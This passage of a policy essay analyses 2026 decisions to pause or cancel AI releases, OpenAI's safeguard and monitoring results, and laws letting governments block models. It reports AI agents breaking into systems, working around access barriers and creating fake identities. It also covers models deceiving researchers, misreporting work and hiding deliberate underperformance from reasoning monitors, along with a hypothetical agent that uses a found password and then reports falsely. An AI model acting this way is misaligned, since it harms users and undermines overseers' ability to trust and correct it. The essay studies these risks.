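Anthropic kept the two-version design for later models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the November versions, which cost 20% less than the June ones and were better at coding, reasoning and interpreting images. Fable 5.2 still had strong filters for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that needed the blocked abilities for security work or biomedical research could apply for Mythos 5.2.

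By then more people could apply for vetted access than in June, so the filters excluded fewer legitimate professionals. But students and independent researchers who can't pass the vetting still get the limited version. Their loss grows as the underlying model improves, unless the filters also become more precise.

Anthropic stopped making new frontier models generally available three weeks after releasing Fable 5.2. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company wanted its safety and security measures to keep up with development. The pause is to last until Anthropic has better classifiers for preventing misuse.

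Anthropic also delayed its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026: *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argued that companies needed to slow down enough to develop AI safely, but still rejected a halt as neither feasible nor desirable.

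Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the announcement came as Anthropic faced growing criticism from people who work on AI safety, many of them former allies, and that the company's shares rose on the news. One day's trading proves little, but investors evidently didn't treat the pause as a disaster.

The pause is consistent with Anthropic's reasoning about Mythos Preview, which it withheld because its safeguards weren't strong enough. A filter that is adequate for one model may be inadequate for the next, because each harmful request that gets through can do more damage. If a new model made the average successful misuse ten times as harmful, Anthropic would have to cut the number of successes by 90% to keep the expected harm the same. It could use a more accurate classifier or a larger safety margin that blocked even more harmless requests.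 The industry hasn't agreed on how much remaining harm is acceptable, so Anthropic will have to judge for itself when its classifiers are good enough to end the pause.

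## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra: a release and a cancellation

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, although it had given the model its highest rating for cyber danger. On 28 September, 25 days later, it cancelled the launch of an updated version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The main worry about GPT-6 Astra was what criminals might do with it, while the worry about GPT-6.1 Astra was what it might do without permission when working for an honest user.

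### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's voluntary set of rules on severe harm. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three kinds of ability that OpenAI tracks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two capability thresholds.

| Threshold | What a model at this level could do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Amplify existing ways of causing severe harm | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release |
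| Critical | Open up unprecedented new ways of causing severe harm | The same, plus safeguards during development |

A Critical rating therefore doesn't forbid a release. The summary gives no figure for how small the remaining risk must be. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own safety leaders, reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

OpenAI's framework covers cyberattacks by criminals, which Anthropic's policy left out. OpenAI therefore had a written threshold for the danger that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview.

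One clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. These conditions would slow a race to weaken safeguards, but the one about overall risk would be easy to meet once criminals were already using a rival's unguarded model. OpenAI defended the release of Astra by pointing to its safeguards and did not rely on this clause.

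### How Astra got its Critical rating

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to tighten security.

On 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. The next day, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company was pausing any internal work with the model if that work didn't yet meet stricter security rules. This was precaution in the mild sense, since OpenAI slowed down before it had proof that Astra had this ability.

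OpenAI gave Astra the rating on 1 September. As OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and turn them into working attacks, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when somebody gives it only a broad goal.

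The system card reports that OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser without giving it any ideas. After 29 hours it had an attack that worked on a version lacking some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. In a separate test on a well-protected operating system, it found several unknown flaws and within 12 hours had a working attack that turned an ordinary user's access into full control. In tests by Irregular, an outside security lab, Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's rating was therefore more cautious than Irregular's results alone would have required.

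### Who got access, and in what order

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after the rating. Its Daybreak programme gives vetted organisations and individuals more access than the public gets. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, and Daybreak Red is for simulated attacks on systems whose owners have agreed to them.

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | What they could use |
|---|---|---|
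| 3 September | Organisations in Daybreak | Astra with full cyber safeguards |
| Planned for the following days | Paying ChatGPT customers and software developers | The same |
| From launch | A small group of testers | Astra for advanced cybersecurity work |
| 5 November | More organisations, and individual researchers, in Daybreak Blue | Astra for defensive work |
| 5 November | Selected customers in Daybreak Red | GPT-6 Cyber, a version trained for security research |

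Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared this rollout to Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, but the waits differed in length. The public waited about nine weeks for a model comparable to Mythos Preview, while OpenAI planned to make ordinary customers wait only days. A stage that short gives a developer little time to learn from the first users. OpenAI's lasting restriction was on the model's abilities. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that, at launch, users could have Astra check the security of code but not create exploits.

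### What the safeguards blocked

The figures below come from OpenAI's system card. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran the last two tests.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity jailbreaks refused | 59% | 91.5% |
| Jailbreaks for severe biological risks refused | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Harmful biology requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless biology requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

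The jailbreak figures exaggerate the improvement, because OpenAI built those tests from prompts designed to jailbreak its earlier models. The tests also measure the model without its external classifiers, so an attacker who jailbroke Astra itself would still have to get past them.

SecureBio's results are a better guide to the trade-off. The share of harmful requests that got through fell by about half, from 33.8% to 17.1%, while the share of harmless requests the system refused rose from 1% to 4.7%. OpenAI reported that Astra refused fewer harmless requests in its general tests, so an average across all subjects would not show the increase in refusals for biologists.

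Security teams lost much more. A team that finds a possible flaw often wants a demonstration that an attacker could use it, so that it can repair the dangerous flaws first. Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for one with the ordinary safeguards, compared with 92% in Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would stop some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

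For these tasks, premise 2 is nearly true of the public version because the safeguards remove almost all of the benefit. Only users who can pass vetting and get into Daybreak regain most of it.

### When the model itself oversteps

The Hugging Face break-in did not require a malicious user, so OpenAI also had to guard against Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised.

One of its tests recreates part of the incident. OpenAI gives the model an extremely hard or impossible hacking task and plants an easier target in the surrounding computer systems. A model that pursues a result by any means can attack the planted target instead. The table compares this test with two others. In the first two rows, OpenAI used the setting that lets the models reason longest.

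| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the planted target | 55.4% | 0% |
| Works around a barrier, such as an "access denied" message | 64% | 19% |
| Causes an unauthorised or harmful outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |

Astra did better on all three, but it still worked around nearly one in five barriers. Most of those situations had low stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without its other safeguards.

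Transformer objected to OpenAI's description of Astra as the world's "most intelligent and aligned model". It cited tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Astra created fake identities and tried to get malicious code accepted into a simulated open-source project. In some cases it did this after being explicitly told not to use the internet. The institute noted that Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, so it might not do the same in a real setting.

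That caveat also weakens the good results, since a model may behave better than usual when it identifies a task as a possible test. When OpenAI simulated its staff's coding work, Astra's reasoning identified a possible test in 8.8% of tasks, compared with 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that finding no failures in its tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

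As a backup, OpenAI runs a monitor that reads Astra's written reasoning and actions and can pause a task. The monitor runs while Astra works, so some harm can happen before it pauses the task. Astra is also better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI told both models to deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it. A monitor that could read only the reasoning caught nearly every case with Sol but fewer than 11% with Astra. Monitors that could also see the actions caught every attack that OpenAI told Astra to make on the planted target, but they were poor at detecting deliberate underperformance.

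Astra misbehaved less in most tests but could hide misbehaviour better when told to. If a later model misbehaved more, OpenAI might have more trouble noticing.

### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Ha (2026), in *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain as saying that developers have to keep a model within its scope while "avoiding laziness" when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than GPT-6 Astra, but it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what users had authorised or on telling them what work it had done. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on both. Gangwar adds that it tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

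The dishonesty makes the overstepping worse. A user can restore wrongly deleted files from a backup if the agent reports the deletion, but if it reports that everything went as planned, the user may not find out until the backup is gone too.

Jain's account supports premise 2 because it treats persistence and overstepping as two ends of one scale. The comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra is evidence against it. Jain's statement gave no figures for GPT-6.1 Astra, so it is hard to judge how far the model fell short or how much persistence it had gained in return.

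Users lost fairly little from the cancellation because they still had GPT-6 Astra, and a newer model arrived seven weeks later. Refusing a release is much easier when a good substitute is already on sale, as was the case with lawn darts.

### Why vetting users would not have helped

OpenAI could have offered GPT-6.1 Astra only to Daybreak members. But vetting checks who users are and what they intend, and this model's problem arose with honest requests. In the Hugging Face incident, the user was OpenAI itself, which any vetting scheme would have approved.

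Suppose a hospital's security engineer asks an agent to check whether a flaw in the patient-record software is real. The agent can't get into the test copy, so it enters the supplier's live system with a password it found. It then reports that it ran the test as instructed. The engineer meant no harm and doesn't know anything needs fixing, and the supplier never agreed to the risk.

Vetting might even increase the danger, because approved users get stronger abilities with fewer refusals. Vetting has some value, since fewer people would run the agent and a trained team is more likely to keep it in an isolated network. But the protection in that network comes from the isolation, which an unvetted user could also set up.

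It makes more sense to limit what the agent can do. OpenAI gives its agents a policy on when they must stop and ask the user, for example before a purchase. In the simulated office work, the policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38% to 7.4%. Astra's rate fell only from 6.8% to 4.3%, and the policy made no real difference to how often Astra leaked data. Asking for approval also works only if the agent honestly describes what it is about to do, and GPT-6.1 Astra had got worse at this.

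### GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.2 Astra

The best evidence that developers can separate persistence from overstepping comes from GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained to attack only the targets a researcher has authorised. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model*, reports that it went out of bounds in 0.07% of runs on the planted-target test, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI observed no violations by GPT-6 Cyber when it added safety instructions.

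GPT-6 Cyber didn't achieve this by giving up early. OpenAI said the model beat Astra on most cyber tasks, and Irregular found the two broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber was stronger on long tasks with many steps, which most need persistence. Still, this was one specialised model on one kind of test. A security researcher can also list the permitted targets in advance, whereas someone who asks an agent to organise a conference can't list every action that would be unwelcome.

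OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", so the company was still examining deception. The release implies that OpenAI thought this model met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra had missed, but it doesn't show that OpenAI separated the two traits. The company could instead have accepted a less persistent model or relied more on its monitors. Distinguishing these possibilities would require comparing GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same tasks and measuring how often each finished the task, overstepped its limits and misreported its work.

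### Objections to both decisions

The strictest objection to releasing GPT-6 Astra is that developers should never release a model to the general public if they rate it Critical. By OpenAI's definition, such a model could open up unprecedented ways of causing severe harm, and only imperfect safeguards keep the public from using that ability. OpenAI found and fixed new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits. Four outside companies found no jailbreaks serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

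I think this objection goes too far as a general rule, because it doesn't account for how much of the dangerous ability the safeguards withhold. The 2.4% completion rate suggests that an ordinary user got little help with building attacks. A stronger complaint is that OpenAI moved too fast. The UK's AI Security Institute did not have enough time to finish testing whether Astra could evade monitoring during long tasks. OpenAI knew that Astra had become harder to monitor, so those results would have been worth a delay of some weeks.

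President Trump has objected to slowing AI development, and Ha mentions a lawsuit that accuses OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to slow it. The lawsuit concerns an alleged agreement between companies, so it is less relevant when one company cancels a launch because of its own test results.

In both cases, outsiders supplied evidence, but OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and leadership decided whether it was good enough. The full report on Astra's safeguards is confidential because parts of it could help attackers. The cancellation shows that OpenAI's process can lead to a refusal, but not that it would do so under strong competitive pressure, for instance if a rival had just taken the lead and OpenAI had no replacement nearly ready.

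Cancelling a launch also doesn't by itself end a model's use inside the company. Jain said OpenAI wants its models to be safe internally too, but described the "extremely high bar" as the one for models it ships to users. OpenAI does require Astra models to pass alignment tests before its staff can use them widely as coding agents. Those tests matter more with each version, because a model that oversteps and misreports its work could do lasting damage while helping to build its successor. GPT-6 Astra was below the High threshold for AI self-improvement, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached it.

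## Laws that would let a government block a release

Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves to hold back Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra. The US government forced Fable 5 off the market for almost three weeks, but only by using an export control. A law written for the purpose could ban dangerous releases and let officials enforce the ban in court, as New York nearly did. Alternatively, it could let an agency stop a release directly, and the European Union has done a version of this.

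### The ban that New York dropped

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI system that did something criminal without meaningful human intervention.

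Developers didn't need approval in advance. The state's attorney general could sue a developer that broke the rule, even before anyone was hurt, and seek up to $10 million for a first violation and a court order to stop the deployment.

The ban probably wouldn't have covered a criminal using a model step by step to break into a hospital, because a human would be directing the attack. Yet this kind of danger led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. The ban also covered harm inflicted by another person only if, among other conditions, the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced it through "alternative design, or security measures, or safety protocols". A developer might have argued that no alternative design exists when a harm is inseparable, as a manufacturer can in New Jersey. The attorney general could have replied that vetting users is a security measure.

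Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* also reports pressure from the technology industry. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amended law omits the ban and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists many duties to publish and report, but none to withhold a dangerous model.

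Hochul's objection had merit, because the original act never defined "unreasonable". A developer that guessed wrong would have risked a large fine, and a cautious one might have withheld a useful model. But courts already apply the word to ordinary products. Without the ban, a company can truthfully report that its model is very dangerous and release it the same day. The legislature could have answered Hochul's objection by defining the term and keeping the ban.

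### Disclosure without permission

The amended RAISE Act closely follows California's SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. Under both laws, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

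A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that neither law requires the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, which the earlier RAISE text required. New York's law therefore covers more harms than the 2025 version but does less to prevent them.

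New York's law doesn't count the risk from information that people can already get in a similar form from a textbook or another source that isn't a general-purpose model. This is a sensible version of marginal risk because developers can't point to a rival's chatbot, so the baseline doesn't rise with every release.

The duty to follow a published framework can work as an indirect ban. If a company's framework rules out releasing a certain kind of model without strong safeguards, releasing one without them would break the law. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In New York, the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue at which a company counts as large.

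Illinois's SB 315, a similar law that takes effect at the start of 2027, will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. This is the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit can reveal that a developer broke its own rules, but the developer doesn't need an auditor's permission to release a model.

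### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". This is a risk that comes from the most capable models and could spread widely, seriously affecting public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers must assess and reduce such risks. They can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it that year, but Meta refused.

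A company that signs the Code's safety chapter must decide, before a release, whether the model's systemic risks are acceptable. It first sets criteria, including measurable levels of risk based largely on what the model can do, and must leave a safety margin for uncertainty. If the risks are unacceptable, the company can't go ahead. It must add safeguards, restrict the release or withhold the model, and then assess the risks again. The company therefore has a duty to refuse some releases, but it chooses the criteria itself and must justify them to the European Commission's AI Office.

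Article 93 of the act lets the Commission overrule a developer's judgement by requesting that it reduce a serious systemic risk, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission can also negotiate with the developer and make the developer's promises binding.

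The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began. The act doesn't require developers to get its approval before a release, so the Commission would often be acting on a model that people already use. A withdrawal could work for a hosted model but not for weights that have already been downloaded. It also covers only the EU market, so a criminal elsewhere could still use the model to attack a European hospital.

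### The executive order and GPT-5.6 Sol

President Trump chose a voluntary process for the United States. His executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get access, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval.

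In August the White House decided not to publish the resulting framework for evaluating AI models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

On 26 June, before the framework existed, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners at the administration's request. OpenAI shared customers' names with the government, which gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Sol was below the Critical threshold for cybersecurity under OpenAI's own rules.

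In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected that this kind of process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including defenders of computer systems, but accepted it as the best route to a wider release. After more testing by CAISI, OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". That was legally correct, but the Commerce Department had forced Fable 5 off the market two weeks before the Sol preview, so OpenAI had reason to worry about refusing. Fear may not fully explain OpenAI's cooperation, because according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the company had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic withdrew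 its models.

The administration kept to voluntary measures in the autumn. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on safety practices. *AISN #83* describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

### Amodei's proposals

Anthropic's chief executive wants binding rules. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argued in June 2026 that disclosure laws such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, all of which Anthropic had supported, were no longer enough. He proposed that qualified outsiders test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four risks:

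- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control over AI systems
- automated research that could speed up the other three

If the tests showed unacceptable risks, the government could block the release. Amodei compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. The comparison works for harms that a developer can fix, since a manufacturer can repair an unsafe plane and resubmit it. But an inseparable harm can't be repaired, so the regulator would have to decide how much harm is worth accepting, and the word "unacceptable" gives it little guidance.

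In his November essay, Amodei now also wanted the government to be able to block the training and internal use of frontier models, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. He also called for limits on how fast AI improves itself and how fast the whole industry advances. Johnson adds that Amodei favoured pausing training when safeguards fall behind, and suggested that Congress let a federal centre decide when a pause is warranted.

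Power over internal use would address the main concern of *Beware delaying public deployment*, which a power over releases alone would not.

### Which harms and benefits count

The table compares the standards. In the third column, "casualties" means deaths and serious injuries.

| Instrument | Who can refuse a release | Harm that counts | Lost benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | The developer, or a court at the attorney general's request | Unreasonable risk of 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Not mentioned |
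| Amended RAISE Act and SB 53 | The developer | Risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage in one incident | Not weighed |
| SB 315 | The developer | Catastrophic risk | Not weighed |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, which must refuse if it finds the risk unacceptable | Systemic risk, by the developer's own criteria | No duty to weigh them |
| Article 93 of the AI Act | The Commission | Mainly systemic risk | Not listed, but EU measures must be proportionate |
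| Executive order of June 2026 | The developer | Cyber ability above a classified threshold | Not weighed, though the order aims to promote innovation |
| Limits on GPT-5.6 Sol | The developer, at the government's request | No published standard | No published standard |
| Amodei's proposals | The government | Unacceptable risk, mainly in the four areas | Not part of the test |

None of these instruments expressly requires anyone to compare the harm of a release with the benefits people would lose without it, although American law on consumer goods requires such a comparison before a ban. Suppose that two models each have a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage, an expected loss of $10 million. One would bring its users $5 billion in benefits, while the other does little that existing models can't. A test based only on risk would give the same result for both, even though the case for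 refusing the second is much stronger.

A court might have corrected this under New York's original ban by weighing the model's risk against its usefulness, as courts do in the risk-utility test. Amodei recognises that regulation can reduce a technology's benefits, but he doesn't include those benefits in his test for blocking a release.

The American standards also don't cover the harm that families attribute to GPT-4o. If a chatbot contributed to 200 separate suicides, no single incident would come near 50 deaths. The EU's definition might cover such harm because it includes effects on public health. Some state laws on chatbots protect minors, but they don't let officials block a general-purpose model for everyone.

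### Objections to a power to block

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance, a form of regulatory capture. Mandatory tests favour large companies, which can pay for them more easily. But Amodei's threshold would spare developers of small models, and Anthropic's own models would be among the first a government might block.

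In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for the industry to slow down. A limit on the industry's pace could help the leader by making it harder for rivals to catch up, so it is more reasonable to suspect regulatory capture here than with safety tests. But Karpf also doubts that the industry should regulate itself, so he objects more to Amodei's influence over the rules than to public control.

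A government could also misuse this power by favouring its friends. Roytburg and Nolan report that critics fear an informal system with no published criteria or appeals lets officials choose which companies reach the market. They quote Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who thinks the United States has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos. Amodei wants legal protection against favouritism and a well-defined process for each decision.

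A written law can't prevent all abuse, but a company can challenge a formal decision in court, as Zen Magnets did successfully. OpenAI had no formal decision to challenge when the government asked it to limit Sol. The danger of political misuse is therefore a better argument for clear criteria and appeals than for keeping the informal system.

The time a review takes is a harder problem. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House postponed signing the June order because of concerns about American competitiveness, then cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30. In Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei calls even six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A 90-day review would use up about three-quarters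 of a four-month lead, and a 30-day review about a quarter.

If every American developer faced the same review, their competitive ranking would change little, but foreign rivals would gain an advantage. A short deadline for the review would limit that advantage, but it might leave too little time for testing, as the UK's AI Security Institute found with GPT-6 Astra.

An American block can't stop a Chinese company from publishing similar weights some months later. Amodei's answer is to combine regulation with export controls on chips, limits on China's remote access to data centres and better protection of model weights. These measures might lengthen the American lead, but they wouldn't make it permanent. Foreign competition is a weaker objection to blocking a release than to blocking training, because the government's own agencies and vetted defenders can still use a model that is blocked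 only from general release. Blocking training would deny them the model too, while a foreign rival might continue training its own.

Congress may soon consider such a law, because Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, thought Republicans might cooperate.

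Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. The Trump administration wants to limit state regulation and has directed agencies to challenge state AI laws it considers too burdensome. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the New York and California laws likely targets, although neither lets the state block a release.
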